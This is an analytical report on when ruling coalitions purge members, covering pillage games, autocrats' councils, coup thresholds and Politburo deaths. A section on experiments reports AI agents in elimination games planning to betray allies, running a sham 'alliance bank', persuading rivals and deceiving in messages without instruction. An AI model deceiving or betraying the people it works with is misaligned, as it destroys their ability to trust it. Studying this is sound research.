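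Results on matching people with partners or jobs are similar. *Matching markets with farsighted couples* (2023) proves that a single matching forms a farsighted stable set exactly when no group wants to break it up in one step. In markets with couples, however, farsighted stable sets with more than one matching can also exist, so foresight sometimes allows more outcomes.

Coalitional sovereignty is the right rule for firms and partnerships, where those who leave can still work, but not for purges. A winning subcoalition has the same power over the people it removes that Ray and Vohra find implausible in Harsanyi's definition.

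### When wealth is power

Everyone's power has stayed fixed in the purges so far, except when someone gave guns away. In a pillage game, the winners take the losers' power along with their wealth. James Jordan introduced these games in *Pillage and property* (2006). People start with some division of wealth, and any coalition can rob a less powerful one at no cost and without risk. A coalition's power depends on its members and on what they own. Under the rules restated in *Strictly monotonic multidimensional sequences and stable sets in pillage games* (2010), a coalition's power never falls when it adds members or when some of its members get richer, and it always rises when all of them get richer.

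The simplest case is one in which power equals wealth. One division then dominates another if the people who gain from the change own more beforehand than the people who lose. With three people and total wealth of 1, nine divisions are stable, namely these three in any order:

- (1, 0, 0), where one person owns everything.
- (1/2, 1/2, 0), where two people balance each other.
- (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), where two people together balance the third.

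One can check external stability from the richest person's share. If he has more than half, he takes everything. If he has less than half, he and the second richest rob the third and settle at half each. If he has exactly half and the other two are unequal, the richer of them robs the poorer. The only divisions left are those on the list. None of these dominates another, because the gainers in any move between them would be no richer than the losers. No other stable set exists, because nothing dominates the first two types and only unstable divisions dominate the third.

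The division (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) raises Harsanyi's objection again. The richest person can rob one of the others, which gives him 3/4, and then rob the last, gaining at both steps. Plain farsighted domination wouldn't let the bystander interfere. Jordan proves that every stable set in a pillage game can be represented as a farsighted core, and this result depends on how the bystander responds. If he expects to be robbed next, he sides with the victim, and the attack fails because their two quarters equal the attacker's half. B refuses to help C against A for the same reason, though in the pillage game the bystander has to fight, not just refuse to take part.

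The trio of 3, 4 and 5 doesn't survive when power is wealth that others can seize. Its members A, B and C hold 25%, 33% and 42% of the total. A and B can take C's wealth and divide it so that each has exactly half. A accepts because he no longer needs to fear B, although he refused when C's power disappeared along with C. Any other pair can do the same to the third member, and nothing determines which pair will.

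I find this less reassuring for A than it looks. If B secretly keeps one rifle more than half, he takes everything, so A's safety depends on an exact count made during a robbery. Every stable division here except sole ownership requires a tie, whereas ties in the elimination model are rare enough to ignore.

### Other ways for wealth to count

In *Stable sets in majority pillage games*, Jordan and Obadia also consider a game in which the larger side wins and wealth only breaks ties between sides of equal size. Only the people a robbery directly affects count, so the robbers needn't be a majority of everyone.

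Giving wealth even this small role rules out many stable sets. In the ordinary majority game, any two of three people can impose any division. The three even splits between two people form a stable set, but there are infinitely many others. One example gives the third person 10% and includes every possible division of the remaining 90% between the other two. Those two cannot agree on a change within this set, since one's gain is the other's loss. Once wealth breaks ties, the richer of the two can rob the poorer, so the set is no longer internally stable. Jordan and Obadia find that with three people, only the even splits remain.

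The result depends on everyone being alike apart from their wealth. *Asymmetric majority pillage games* lets people also differ in the strength they bring to a coalition. With three people, the core can take only eight forms and contains at most six divisions of the wealth. For each form, the stable set is either unique or doesn't exist, so an observer who knew everyone's strength might still get no prediction. Larger groups can have too many stable sets to give a single prediction. In *Pillage games with multiple stable sets*, MacKenzie, Kerber and Rowat (2015) construct games for more than four people with up to 2^((n − 1)/3) stable sets, where n is the number of people, so a group of ten can have eight. Their games give up anonymity, the assumption that it doesn't matter who holds the wealth.

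Power that comes with property can also prevent improvements. Jordan's *Power and efficiency in production pillage games* uses land reform as an example. Redistribution may raise total production by enough to compensate the landowners and still leave the new owners better off. But the landowners' strength comes from their land, so once they hand it over they can't force anyone to pay them. They therefore block the reform, and everyone stays poorer than necessary. They would agree if the new owners could bind themselves to pay.

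## Checking whether members can bind one another

Jordan's landowners block reform because nobody could hold the other side to its promise, and A (power 3) refuses to help B (power 4) purge C (power 5) for the same reason. One can check whether a particular group has this problem. B keeps his word only if he would lose more than he gains by breaking it, so somebody must notice the breach and be both able and willing to punish him. Nobody can do that in a group of only A and B, but a larger group may include someone who can.

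### Supporters who talk to one another

In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) studies a leader who needs captains to defeat challengers. The captains have to fight before the leader pays them, and once he has won, he could do without them until the next challenge. Whether they believe his promise to pay depends on what the other captains would do if he cheated one of them.

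Myerson calls a leader absolute if he deals with each captain separately. When such a leader cheats one captain, only that captain deserts him. In a "weak court" the captains meet regularly, so they all hear the cheated captain's complaint and refuse to fight for the leader next time. In a "strong court" they depose him at once.

In Myerson's example, the ruler collects 90 a year, a challenger arrives every five years on average, a battle costs each captain 5, and everyone discounts the future at 5% a year. Suppose the leader and his rivals have 30 captains each, so that he wins half of his battles. A captain then fights only if his yearly pay is at least

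5 × (0.05 + 0.2) / 0.5 = 2.5,

where 0.2 is the number of challenges per year. The 30 captains cost 75, which leaves the leader 15 a year. Allowing for the risk of defeat, that income is worth 100 to him (own arithmetic). If he pays nobody, he keeps the whole 90 until the next challenger defeats him, which is worth 360. A weak court therefore can't keep him honest, since his punishment comes only with the next challenge. A strong court can, because cheating would leave him with nothing.

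| What the others do if the leader cheats one captain | Largest rival force against which he can still recruit |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because they don't find out | 12 |
| They refuse to fight next time | 16 |
| They depose him at once | 38 |

In this example, leaders with strong courts settle on 30 captains each, and a leader without a strong court can't recruit anyone when competing against them. An ambitious leader therefore gains by giving his supporters the means to overthrow him.

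But the captains he hasn't cheated also need a reason to act. Myerson argues that each captain supports the leader only while he expects the others to. Six captains facing 30 rivals wouldn't find fighting worthwhile even if the leader divided his entire income among them. So if everyone expects the leader to lose his support when a cheated captain complains, each captain does better to desert him after a complaint. But the captains can also expect one another to keep supporting him, which gives each a reason to stay, and then the same council does nothing.

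The leader can also try to buy the others' silence with the victim's pay. Dividing it among 29 remaining captains gives each a raise of about 3%, but dividing it between two gives each a raise of 50% (own arithmetic). A council is therefore a better safeguard in a group of thirty than in a group of three.

To find out whether a council binds its leader, one should look at what the unharmed members did the last time he mistreated one of them. One should also check whether the council controls recruitment because, as Myerson points out, a leader who can freely replace his supporters has no reason to pay the old ones. The council may still fail to protect people whom its members don't regard as their own.

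Stalin and Ivan the Terrible abused their own courtiers. Myerson explains that a tyrant can do this by making courtiers so suspicious of one another that nobody dares to coordinate against him. He considers such cases exceptional because nobody would knowingly help a future tyrant to power, but this doesn't protect courtiers who have already done so by mistake.

A council without a leader may be weak because it is too small. If its members insist on equal shares, they prefer to recruit fewer people, since each recruit costs them more than a captain on minimum pay would. In Myerson's example, such oligarchies settle at 18 members, while a single leader has 30 captains.

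### A leader who outgrows his council

A council can also lose its hold on a leader who becomes too strong. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016), in *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*, show this with a leader who faces two challenges in a row and two notables who can help him. He survives a challenge for certain if both help, with probability λ if one does, and never if neither does. After the first challenge, he can pay them for their help.

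Suppose, to use invented numbers, that helping costs a notable 3 each time, and that if the leader survives both challenges, each notable gets 4 and the leader gets 5. Helping twice costs 6, so the leader must pay each notable 2 to make up the difference, which leaves him 1. If he secretly pays only one, he expects 5λ − 2, which is more than 1 once λ is above 0.6. A council prevents this cheating because both notables would learn of it and stop helping. But once λ is above 0.75, a notable gains by helping even if the other doesn't, so the leader no longer has to fear that they will desert him.

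The council therefore matters only when λ is between 0.6 and 0.75. Below that range, the leader is so weak that he pays both notables anyway.

A leader can try to move out of this range while in office. In *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009), Svolik describes a dictator who uses his position to acquire power at his colleagues' expense, while they try to deter him by threatening a coup. They can't observe everything he does, so they must judge from incomplete evidence whether he is taking power. Svolik calls the dictatorship contested while their threat is credible, and established once it no longer is.

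A simple calculation, which is not Svolik's, shows where that point might lie. Suppose the leader holds a share z of the group's power and benefits and his colleagues, acting together, hold the rest. They believe with probability g that he is about to take everything. If they attempt a coup, they succeed with probability 1 − z and get everything, and failure is as bad for them as ruling alone would be good. The coup is worth 1 − 2z to them, and waiting is worth (1 − g)(1 − z). They strike if

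g > z / (1 − z).

A leader with 20% of the power is safe until his colleagues are 25% sure, and one with 40% is safe until they are 67% sure. If he has more than half, they won't act even if they are certain. Each step he takes unnoticed therefore raises the evidence they need before they will stop the next one.

If colleagues strike whenever they are at least 25% sure that the leader is taking power, up to three quarters of their coups will target a leader who wasn't. They also have to trust one another. If A fears being left alone with B once C is removed, A may let C gather power.

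Whether colleagues can still resist depends partly on what their offices give them. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain a leader only if they change the distribution of power. Ministers with real access to the state gain resources and followers, and over time become plausible challengers. Their threat to rebel then makes the leader keep the bargain. A post with a title but no budget or troops of its own would not create that threat.

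The existence of a council is poor evidence that members can bind one another. Timoneda argues in *Institutions as Signals* that dictators in times of weakness bring more people into the ruling coalition, then create visible institutions to advertise their support, which makes coups less likely and less successful. A new council may therefore mainly be a sign that the leader was worried. A better check is who can move soldiers or money without his signature, and whether fewer people can do so than before.

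### Killing the loser or sparing him

Colleagues would be readier to resist a leader if failure didn't cost them their lives. If it left them alive but with nothing, the leader in the calculation above would be safe only if he held all the power. Whether losers survive may depend on what winners have done before. *The Killing Game* (Egorov and Sonin, 2015) examines this in a setting where the winner of a fight for power can execute or spare the loser. A spared loser may return, but a winner who executes his rival has to expect the same treatment if he later loses.

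This version of the game is simplified, and the arithmetic is this report's own. A ruler gets 1 per period, and each side is equally likely to win a fight. If the ruler spares the loser, the loser challenges him again in the next period. If he executes the loser, he gets one period without a challenge before a new challenger appears. Death counts as zero, and the discount factor β is 0.9.

In a group that practises mercy, winners execute anyone who has executed a rival without good cause and spare everyone else. A new ruler's position is worth 5.5 to him if he spares a rival with a clean record. If he executes that rival, he enjoys his quiet period, but the next person to beat him will kill him, so his position is worth only 3.2. Winners have a selfish reason to execute killers, since a killer who returned and won would kill them.

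In a group where every loser dies, whatever his record, a ruler earns no gratitude by sparing a defeated rival. Sparing him makes the next fight come sooner, and the ruler still dies if he loses it. The ruler's position is worth 2.4 if he spares the rival and 3.2 if he executes him, so he chooses execution.

The same people, with the same patience β, can sustain either mercy or executions. Mercy requires β to be at least 0.73, whereas executions can persist at any β. Even a beaten contender in the merciful group, whose payoff is 4.5, is better off than the ruler of the group that executes.

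The best evidence of whether members of a real group can bind one another is what happened to its past losers, especially those who had never killed anyone. If they live at home undisturbed, a member can reasonably expect to survive defeat. The custom of sparing such losers is fragile because it depends on everyone agreeing about who deserved to die. A winner who can persuade others that his rival was a murderer can kill him without damaging his own reputation.

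A group that has started to kill may also find it hard to stop. In another model, Egorov and Sonin find that repression reduces the threat to a ruler but raises what he stands to lose. He then picks subordinates more for loyalty than for competence, and his decisions get worse.

### Ruling parties and agreed succession

A ruling party can make its members less afraid of losing office, even if they can't count on the winner's mercy. Magaloni (2008), in *Credible power sharing and the longevity of authoritarian rule*, argues that a dictator's promise to share power is credible if the party actually controls access to political posts and members expect it to last. Someone who loses out this year then has reason to wait for a later turn. Gehlbach and colleagues describe related models in which members work for the party early in their careers in the hope of later rewards, which they would lose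 if it collapsed.

An agreed date for the leader's departure works in a similar way. Suppose a rival is certain to succeed the leader in five periods. At β = 0.9, that prospect is worth 59% as much as ruling now, so he won't attempt a coup with a lower chance of success, even if the only penalty for failure is losing the succession. The figure drops to 35% if the wait is ten periods, and to 15% if he has only a one in four chance of being chosen after five periods (own arithmetic, ignoring what he earns while he waits).

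Making removal survivable reduces bloodshed but can also make purges easier to arrange. In the trio of 3, 4 and 5, A refuses to help B partly because he fears being purged afterward. If A could count on a pension of 10% of the resource after his own purge, he would join B whenever β is below 0.54, instead of 0.42. At β = 0.9, he would need a pension of about 23% to join, almost the 25% he already has (own arithmetic).

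Egorov and Sonin name the Communist parties of the Soviet Union and China and Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party as parties that were the main instrument of government for much of the twentieth century. They also model how such parties manage to replace their top leaders regularly. To judge whether a party can do this, one can check whether its leaders have left on schedule when they would have preferred to stay, and whether they kept their freedom afterwards. Statutes alone are weak evidence, because a strong enough leader can change them. Egorov and Sonin note, for example, that China's government has recently eliminated restrictions on the paramount leader's power.

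### Followers who fear replacement

Some ruling groups stay together because promises don't hold. In selectorate theory, which came up earlier as the reason a challenger must pay a premium, a leader needs the support of W people, his winning coalition, drawn from a larger pool of S people who are eligible for it, the selectorate. Gehlbach and colleagues give a simple version. A challenger with revenue R can offer each of his backers at most R/W. But once in power he will choose his favourites from the whole pool, so a defector has only a W/S chance of being among them. The offer is worth

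(W/S) × (R/W) = R/S,

and the incumbent keeps his supporters by paying each of them that much.

With a revenue of 100 and a coalition of 10 drawn from a pool of 100, the leader pays each supporter 1 and keeps 90. If defectors were sure of a place under the challenger, he would have to pay each supporter 10 and keep nothing (own arithmetic). Gehlbach and colleagues acknowledge an inconsistency, since the challenger can promise a sum but cannot promise who will get it, and point out that it disappears in the version of the model that runs forever.

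This protects the leader but does very little for his followers. It also explains why a leader would want a large pool of possible replacements, while the courtiers in Myerson's model need to control recruitment themselves. The leader loses this advantage when a challenger has a close-knit faction whose members trust him to keep them. One can test whether a leader still has it by comparing the people who carried out earlier takeovers with those who held office a year later. If the two groups largely match, supporters have little reason to fear a change of leader.

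### If signed agreements did bind

Models at the other extreme let members make binding agreements. Heitzig (2026), in *Does the grand coalition form?*, considers players such as countries that link their carbon markets. Everyone covered by an agreement must sign it, and the members then coordinate fully. A bloc that has signed one agreement can join a wider one as a unit. In one version, a single member can end an agreement, which also ends any wider agreement that contains it.

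Heitzig proves that once the players reach an agreement that includes everyone, they never dissolve it, however patient they are. Three players always reach such an agreement. Four or more may have trouble doing so, because whoever is currently doing well can refuse to commit to a division measured from the current position. He leaves open whether the players might then keep forming and ending smaller agreements forever, in no fixed order.

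These results do not imply that A, B and C would stay together, even if they could sign binding contracts. Heitzig assumes that full cooperation creates a surplus, so everyone can gain from including the last outsider. A junta dividing a fixed resource has no such surplus, so A and B would use a binding contract to shut C out, as Riker expected.

Heitzig also assumes that members can compensate one another without limit, which he says is easy to overlook. If they can't, he reports, an agreement among everyone still lasts, but there is much less reason to expect them to reach it. Compensation is severely limited in a junta, because members can't hand over their officers' loyalty and any gift of guns changes who can purge whom.

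A model with binding agreements is right only if some enforcer can act against the strongest member. The enforcer could be a court whose orders the army obeys, a foreign power with troops nearby, or perhaps an automated system that no member can switch off. Evidence for such an enforcer would be a case in which the strongest member lost a dispute and complied, although he could have gained by refusing. An enforcer strong enough to compel him may also be strong enough to take his place, in which case its power must be included in the calculation along with the power of A, B and C.

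## What people and AI agents do in elimination games

In a laboratory, the experimenter can enforce deals between players. If two players agree to split a prize 60 to 40, the experimenter pays them 60 and 40, and neither can turn on the other afterwards. The theory of Acemoglu and colleagues is about groups, such as juntas, that have no such enforcer. No known experiment directly tests the theory's central prediction, that A refuses to help B purge C. Several experiments test parts of the theory, and AI agents have recently played many games in which players vote one another out.

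### Three players and one alliance

The sociologist Theodore Caplow published a theory of coalitions among three people of unequal strength in 1956. He assumed that everyone wants to control as many of the others as possible, and that the stronger partner in a coalition controls the weaker. When any two of the three can beat the third, as with strengths of 3, 4 and 5, he expected the weakest member to ally with one of the other two, because the middle member wouldn't join the strongest and be controlled by him.

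In 1957, Edgar Vinacke and Abe Arkoff had groups of three students play a board game. Each player's weight set how fast he moved, so the heaviest player won unless the other two combined their weights. Partners agreed how to divide a prize of points. With weights of 2, 3 and 4, the two weaker players allied against the strongest in about two thirds of the games.

William Gamson's prediction of proportional shares fits this better than Caplow's theory, because with proportional shares each partner does best in the winning coalition with the smallest total. The player with 2 gets 40% by joining the player with 3, but only 33% by joining the player with 4. The player with 3 gets 60% by joining the player with 2, but only 43% by joining the player with 4. These percentages were calculated for this report, as were all later figures in this section without a named source.

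Replications disagreed, and David Kline's thesis on these experiments described two patterns in the results. In some, the two weaker players unite and divide the payoff in proportion to their resources. In others, all three pairs form equally often and the partners split the payoff evenly. Kline argued that three extraneous factors, including unequal status between the players, could have produced these results. The second pattern is what one would expect if players notice that the weights hardly matter. Any two players can win together, so the player with weight 2 is worth as much to a partner as the player with weight 4 and has no reason to accept less than half.

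Ivan Preston suggested another reason why weak players might fail to unite. He hypothesised that competitive people, who see an alliance as temporary, seek the strongest partner available, although they would gain more by joining another weak player. He expected them to correct this with experience.

Shelly (1968) compared dividing the payoff in proportion to strength with dividing it equally. Acemoglu and colleagues use the proportional rule in their simplest model, and it leaves partners nothing to bargain over. Under that rule, the medium and weak players allied in almost every case.

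These results fit the theory's prediction for partners who can commit to each other, because the game ends once they have won and they have no chance to turn on each other. If a second round gave them that chance, players with weights of 2, 3 and 4 should all stay together.

An apex game would be a good place to add an elimination round. One strong player can win with any single weak partner, and the weak players can win only if they all unite against him. Each weak player is tempted to desert the others and join the strong one. In *Selective Incentives in an Apex Game*, Oliver used this game to test how rewards and penalties aimed at individuals affect collective action, and her results confirmed her predictions.

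The threat of a later purge would remove that temptation. Suppose the strong player has power 5 and the weak ones have 2, 2.1 and 2.2. Any weak player who joins him in a pair or a trio will be purged next, because he outweighs the other members combined. The three weak players together have 6.3, and none of them outweighs the other two. Acemoglu and colleagues' theory therefore predicts that they will unite to remove him, even with no reward for loyalty.

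### Groups that choose a victim

Abbink and Doğan (2019) introduced the "mobbing game" in *How to choose your victim*. Each player in a group of four has an equal vote and can nominate one of the others or nobody. If three players nominate the fourth, he loses his payoff and they gain. They ran 42 sessions in Amsterdam and Cologne with 860 participants, who played for money.

Groups often agreed on a victim even when the gain was modest, and did so more often when it was larger. *How to Choose Your Victim* (2013), the working-paper version, found that wealth didn't help them choose, since richer and poorer players stood out equally as targets. The experiments also tested whether players join a mob for fear of becoming its victim if they don't, and found no evidence that this fear explains mobbing. This counts slightly against the spiral in which A joins B only because he expects B and C to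 strike first, although victims in the mobbing game lose money rather than their place in the group.

Mobbing can be a reasonable gamble among equals. Suppose four equal members decide by majority and removal is final. Any three can remove the fourth, and two of the three can then remove the third, leaving an evenly balanced pair. By the strict definition the group of four is self-enforcing, since no trio of equals lasts. But a member who joins the first purge, and thinks each of the three purgers is equally likely to be removed next, has a two-thirds chance of ending up with half of the resource. That gives him an average share of 33%, against 25% if nobody is removed. The theory's prediction is therefore weakest for groups of equals, which most experiments use.

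Later experiments let the group talk first, including one in Seidel's (2025) dissertation. In one experiment with communication, players nominated victims less often, but how often the group agreed on a victim did not change significantly.

### AI agents in a truel and a pirate crew

*How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) includes two games in which removal is final, played by language models (AI systems that read and write text). Ten copies of one model played against one another, and the researchers ran each game five times. They tested thirteen models from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

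The first game, Battle Royale, is a ten-player version of the truel, with hit rates from 35% to 80%. The weakest player fires first, and players can miss on purpose. The score is the percentage of shots aimed at the strongest opponent. The latest version of GPT-3.5 tested averaged 28.6. Shooting at random would score about 31 if the group spent the same number of turns at each size from ten down to two, so GPT-3.5 did no better than chance. GPT-4 Turbo scored 86.8, and Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open model tested, scored 92.7.

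A high score doesn't guarantee good play, because shooting at the strongest can be a mistake with more than three players, and the score counts a deliberate miss as an error. The GPT-3.5 agents neglected deliberate misses even when these would have helped most. In one game, players with hit rates of 65%, 70% and 80% remained, and it was the weakest one's turn. It would have won about 72% of the time by missing on purpose, if the other two had then aimed at each other. It fired at the strongest instead, which cut its chances to about 39%.

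Of the games in these experiments, the second comes closest to A's reasoning. Ten pirates of different rank divide 100 gold coins. The most senior proposes a division, and the game ends if at least half the crew, including him, accept it. Otherwise they throw him overboard and the next in rank proposes. Pirates care first about survival, then about gold, then about getting rid of others.

The game can be solved by working backwards. When two pirates are left, the senior one keeps everything, because his own vote is half the total. When three are left, the most junior knows he will get nothing if the proposal fails, so one coin buys his vote. By the same reasoning, the first of ten pirates can keep 96 coins and give one each to the third, fifth, seventh and ninth.

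In Huang and colleagues' sample game, the first GPT-3.5 pirate claimed all 100 coins, and the others threw him overboard. The second claimed 99, and they threw him overboard too. The third took 50, gave the lowest-ranked pirate 44 and everyone else one coin, and won unanimous approval, although he could have kept 97 and still won the vote. The proposers failed to foresee how the others would vote. The voters did better, and in the first round all of them were right to refuse.

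Scores in this game combine the quality of proposals and votes. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored highest, at 87.9. Llama 3.1 405B, which led in Battle Royale, scored only 65.6, and its scores varied widely between runs. It may have done worse here because "aim at the strongest" works as a rule of thumb in Battle Royale, whereas the pirates have to reason back from the end of the game.

### Voting players out

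In 2025 and 2026, researchers and hobbyists built larger elimination games, several modelled on the television show *Survivor*. Murphy (2026), in *Agent Island*, recorded 999 games among 49 models. Each game starts with seven players, who have anonymous labels. In each round, they talk in pairs, make speeches and secretly vote someone out. After five rounds, the five eliminated players choose the winner from the last two.

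GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games (45%), while a player of average skill would win one in seven. Its strength clearly didn't hurt it. But the players were anonymous, so its opponents couldn't unite against it because of its reputation, as the weaker members of a junta could.

Murphy prints extracts from one game that closely follows Tullock's chain of purges. With five players left, PXBB, XTFR and ZJLW voted out QSZX. In the next round, PXBB and XTFR voted against FDDZ, who was also eliminated. With only the three allies left, ZJLW was in a position like A's after helping B. XTFR voted against ZJLW despite what XTFR called "strong ties", and PXBB beat XTFR in the final.

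None of the three players who voted against QSZX explained their choice by what would happen in later rounds. They criticised QSZX's speech as vague and too concerned with alliances. FDDZ, who voted the other way, did count the members of the rival bloc and tried to break it up. These are the models' stated reasons in one game out of 999, and they may not be what produced the votes. The game logs are public, so somebody could count how often players mention the next elimination.

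The eliminated players' votes also test the theory's assumption that excluded people don't care who rules. When the two finalists came from different companies, Murphy found that voters were 8.3 percentage points more likely to back a finalist from their own model's company. The effect was largest for OpenAI's models, at 15.7 points, and too small to detect reliably for Anthropic's. If excluded members care who wins, a plotter has to consider their preferences too, at least when they keep a vote.

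Some AI players do state A's argument outright. *Elimination Game Benchmark*, by the programmer lechmazur, describes a similar contest with eight players, private conversations and a jury. Its early-2025 ranking covers 24 models in roughly 1,200 games. A reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet warned a rival that in the rival's own alliance "someone becomes expendable once I'm gone". DeepSeek R1 told an ally that another player would target him next if he defected. Another Claude 3.7 Sonnet player decided to drop its closest ally because that ally seemed too strong to face in the final rounds.

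So at least some agents can reason more than one elimination ahead, or can make that argument when it helps them survive. How often they do so is unknown, because lechmazur chose these quotations for entertainment. In the first two, the agent is trying to persuade someone, and nothing shows whether the listeners changed their votes.

Agents can fail at much simpler foresight. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) adds a player called the Jester to a party game in which hidden werewolves try to outlast the villagers, and the group votes people out. The Jester wins if the others vote him out. GPT-4.1 playing the werewolves voted him out on the first day in 60 to 70% of games, and the Jester won 60 to 70% of all games. The study had only 60 games across three models, each tested with and without a learning procedure, so these rates come from ten games per setting if Mittal divided the games evenly.

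In *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), four AI models debate and vote to eliminate whoever made the worst proposal. OpenAI's o3 won the most debates, and voters rejected Gemini 2.5 Pro least often. In most debates, voters eliminated Claude Opus 4 first and Grok 4 second. That order matches the models' standing in a public ranking, so the strongest survived. Voters did not purge them as future threats, but they had been asked to judge the quality of proposals.

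### So Long Sucker

Mel Hausner, John Nash, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik devised a board game in 1950 that forces players to break alliances. *So Long Sucker* (De Carufel and Jerade, 2024) sets out its rules. Each of four players starts with chips of their own colour (seven in Nash's version) and places them on piles. When two chips of the same colour lie on top of each other, the player of that colour captures the pile, discards at least one chip and keeps the others. A player who has to move but has no chips is out unless somebody donates one. The last player left wins.

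Players can make deals openly at any time, and anyone can break them, which is the lack of commitment that Acemoglu and colleagues assume. Players need deals because they can guarantee a capture only with another player's help. Power is hard to measure because a player's chip count doesn't correlate with winning, and a player can win with no chips. The game therefore can't test predictions that depend on each member's strength.

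Sharan and Adak (2024), in *Reinforcing Competitive Multi-Agents for Playing 'So Long Sucker'*, used three standard algorithms to train agents by trial and error. The agents learned to make legal moves but only partly learned the game's strategy.

Four language models, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B, played the game against one another 146 times in January 2026 on a self-published website, *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*. In short games with three chips each, GPT-OSS won 67% and Gemini 9%. With seven chips each, Gemini won 70% and GPT-OSS 20%. Gemini would offer to hold an ally's chips for safekeeping in an "alliance bank" and later close the bank. In one private note, it planned to ally with Blue to eliminate Yellow and then betray Blue.

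In games that 605 people each played to the end against three models, the people won 88.4% of the time. Of the models' captures that hurt another player, 86% hit another model, compared with the 67% expected if they had picked targets at random among their three opponents. The weaker players therefore did not unite against the stronger one, and the models attacked the person, who usually won, less often than chance would predict.

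The website's conclusions need more caution than its figures for wins. It gives a total of 698 games, but 146 and 605 make 751. Most of the difference in how often people attacked Kimi K2 and Qwen3 comes from how many seats each model had. Kimi K2 filled about 55% of the models' seats in the line-ups the site lists and received 51.1% of people's attacks, while Qwen3 filled fewer than 6% and received 3.9%. This weakens the site's argument that being ignored is the best strategy, which is based on Qwen3 winning most often against people while receiving few of their attacks. The claim that mixed teams of models are hardest to beat is based on one line-up that played five games.

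Only about one in six visitors who made a move finished a game. According to the site, hardly any of those who quit had been eliminated, but players may quit when they are about to lose.

### Stakes, prompts and puzzles from the training data

The people in these experiments risked points or modest sums. In the mobbing game, larger gains produced more victims, which suggests that stakes matter, but no laboratory experiment can match the stakes of a real purge. Murphy's models got no reward for winning, and he warns that they might behave differently if more were at stake.

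The rules of elimination games often require players to betray one another. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes an exclusion game in which every agent has to name someone to remove in each round, and the agents win only if the group shrinks to a set size in time. An agent's vote to remove someone in such a game is therefore no evidence that it would do so if it could decline.

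Agents also deceive without such instructions. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues put GPT-5.4 agents into a resource-gathering simulation with prompts that mentioned neither deception nor strategy. Agents with fully aligned goals deceived in 28.65% of their messages and competing agents in 21.65%, which is puzzling if deception is a means of beating rivals.

Models may also know the answers already, since Huang and colleagues think the standard versions of their games are probably in the training data. When they changed the settings to check, GPT-3.5 still did well in the pirate game, though rewording the instructions changed its scores considerably. Asking it to think step by step raised its overall score from 45.9 to 57.9, but neither the truel nor the pirate game is among the examples of improvement they name.

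### What a direct test needs

Testing the central prediction requires a game in which members have known, unequal power, removal is final, and the group can choose to stay together. Each of the games above lacks at least one of these features.

| Game | Known differences in power | Losers out for good | Group can stay whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinacke and Arkoff's board game | Yes | No | No, one side has to win |
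| Mobbing game | No | No | Yes |
| Battle Royale | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pirate Game | Rank only | Yes | Yes |
| *Survivor*-style games | No | No, they choose the winner | No |
| So Long Sucker | They change during play | Yes | No |

A better test would be simple to run with people or AI agents. Three players with powers of 11, 13 and 17 would play the basic elimination game under majority rule, and the survivors would share a prize once nobody wants another vote. The same reasoning applies to these powers as to 3, 4 and 5, but they are less likely to appear in training data. The player with 11 should refuse every proposal to remove someone.

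A player might refuse because he finds it unfair to exclude anyone, rather than because he is looking ahead. So some groups should play a version that ends after the first removal. There the players with 11 and 13 should remove the third at once, as the weaker players usually did in the experiments of the 1950s and 1960s. If the weakest player refuses only when a second vote can follow, he is looking ahead.

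## Comparing the theory with real regimes

Members of real ruling groups risked more than laboratory subjects can, but nobody recorded how much power each member held. The theory is therefore hard to test, because an outcome it rules out under one distribution of power is often the one it predicts under another. The most useful cases are ones where an event the members did not cause, such as a natural death, changed the balance of power.

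### The Soviet Politburo

Acemoglu and colleagues use the Politburo, the inner committee of the Soviet Communist Party, as an example in their 2008 journal article. Of the 40 members appointed between 1919 and 1952, only 12 survived through 1952, and 17 of the 28 deaths were executions. Most of the killing took place in the late 1930s. Of the men who held full seats after the March 1939 party congress, only one, the economic planner Nikolai Voznesensky, was executed while Stalin was alive.

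To explain why the Politburo was murderous in some years and quiet in others, they imagine one with five members, whose powers are 3, 4, 5, 10 and, for Stalin, 20. The other four have a combined power of 22 and could remove him, but the three weakest would then purge the member with 10. So that member won't help, and all five stay. If any of the four dies, the remaining three have at most 19, and Stalin can remove them all. If Stalin dies, the three weakest purge the member with 10, whom Gehlbach and colleagues identify as Lavrentii Beria, the former secret police chief.

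Acemoglu and colleagues apply the example to three episodes: the suicides of Mikhail Tomsky and Sergo Ordzhonikidze, the death of Andrei Zhdanov, and the death of Stalin. The table leaves out Tomsky, for reasons given below, and adds Mikhail Kalinin, another member who died in office.

| Death | What the example implies | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordzhonikidze, suicide, February 1937 | Stalin removes everyone else | Many executions, but Molotov, Kaganovich, Voroshilov and Mikoyan kept their seats |
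| Kalinin, illness, June 1946 | Stalin removes everyone else | No execution of a Politburo member for four years |
| Zhdanov, heart disease, August 1948 | Stalin removes everyone else | Execution of Voznesensky and other associates of Zhdanov in 1950; most members stayed |
| Stalin, stroke, March 1953 | The others remove the strongest survivor | Beria's arrest in June and execution in December |

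The article dates the suicides of Tomsky and Ordzhonikidze to 1937–1938, but Tomsky shot himself in August 1936, after defendants in the first Moscow show trial had named him as an accomplice. He had lost his Politburo seat in 1930, so his death could not have changed the balance of power there. Ordzhonikidze, who ran heavy industry, died after the police had arrested his brother and a court had condemned his deputy. The purge was therefore under way before either man died, and the suicides look more like its results than its causes.

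Two later victims were in a position like that of A, the member who refuses to help with a purge because he would be next. Stanislav Kosior and Vlas Chubar sat on the Politburo while it turned on its former members Nikolai Bukharin and Alexei Rykov, and the regime shot both of them in February 1939. Supporting a purge didn't protect them, but nobody knows whether they could have safely refused.

Kalinin's death is hard to reconcile with the example, in which losing even the weakest member frees Stalin to remove everyone else. The Politburo had just admitted Beria and Georgii Malenkov as full members, which may have made up for the loss. But the basic model has no recruitment, and if new members can restore the balance, it no longer gives a definite prediction about what follows a death.

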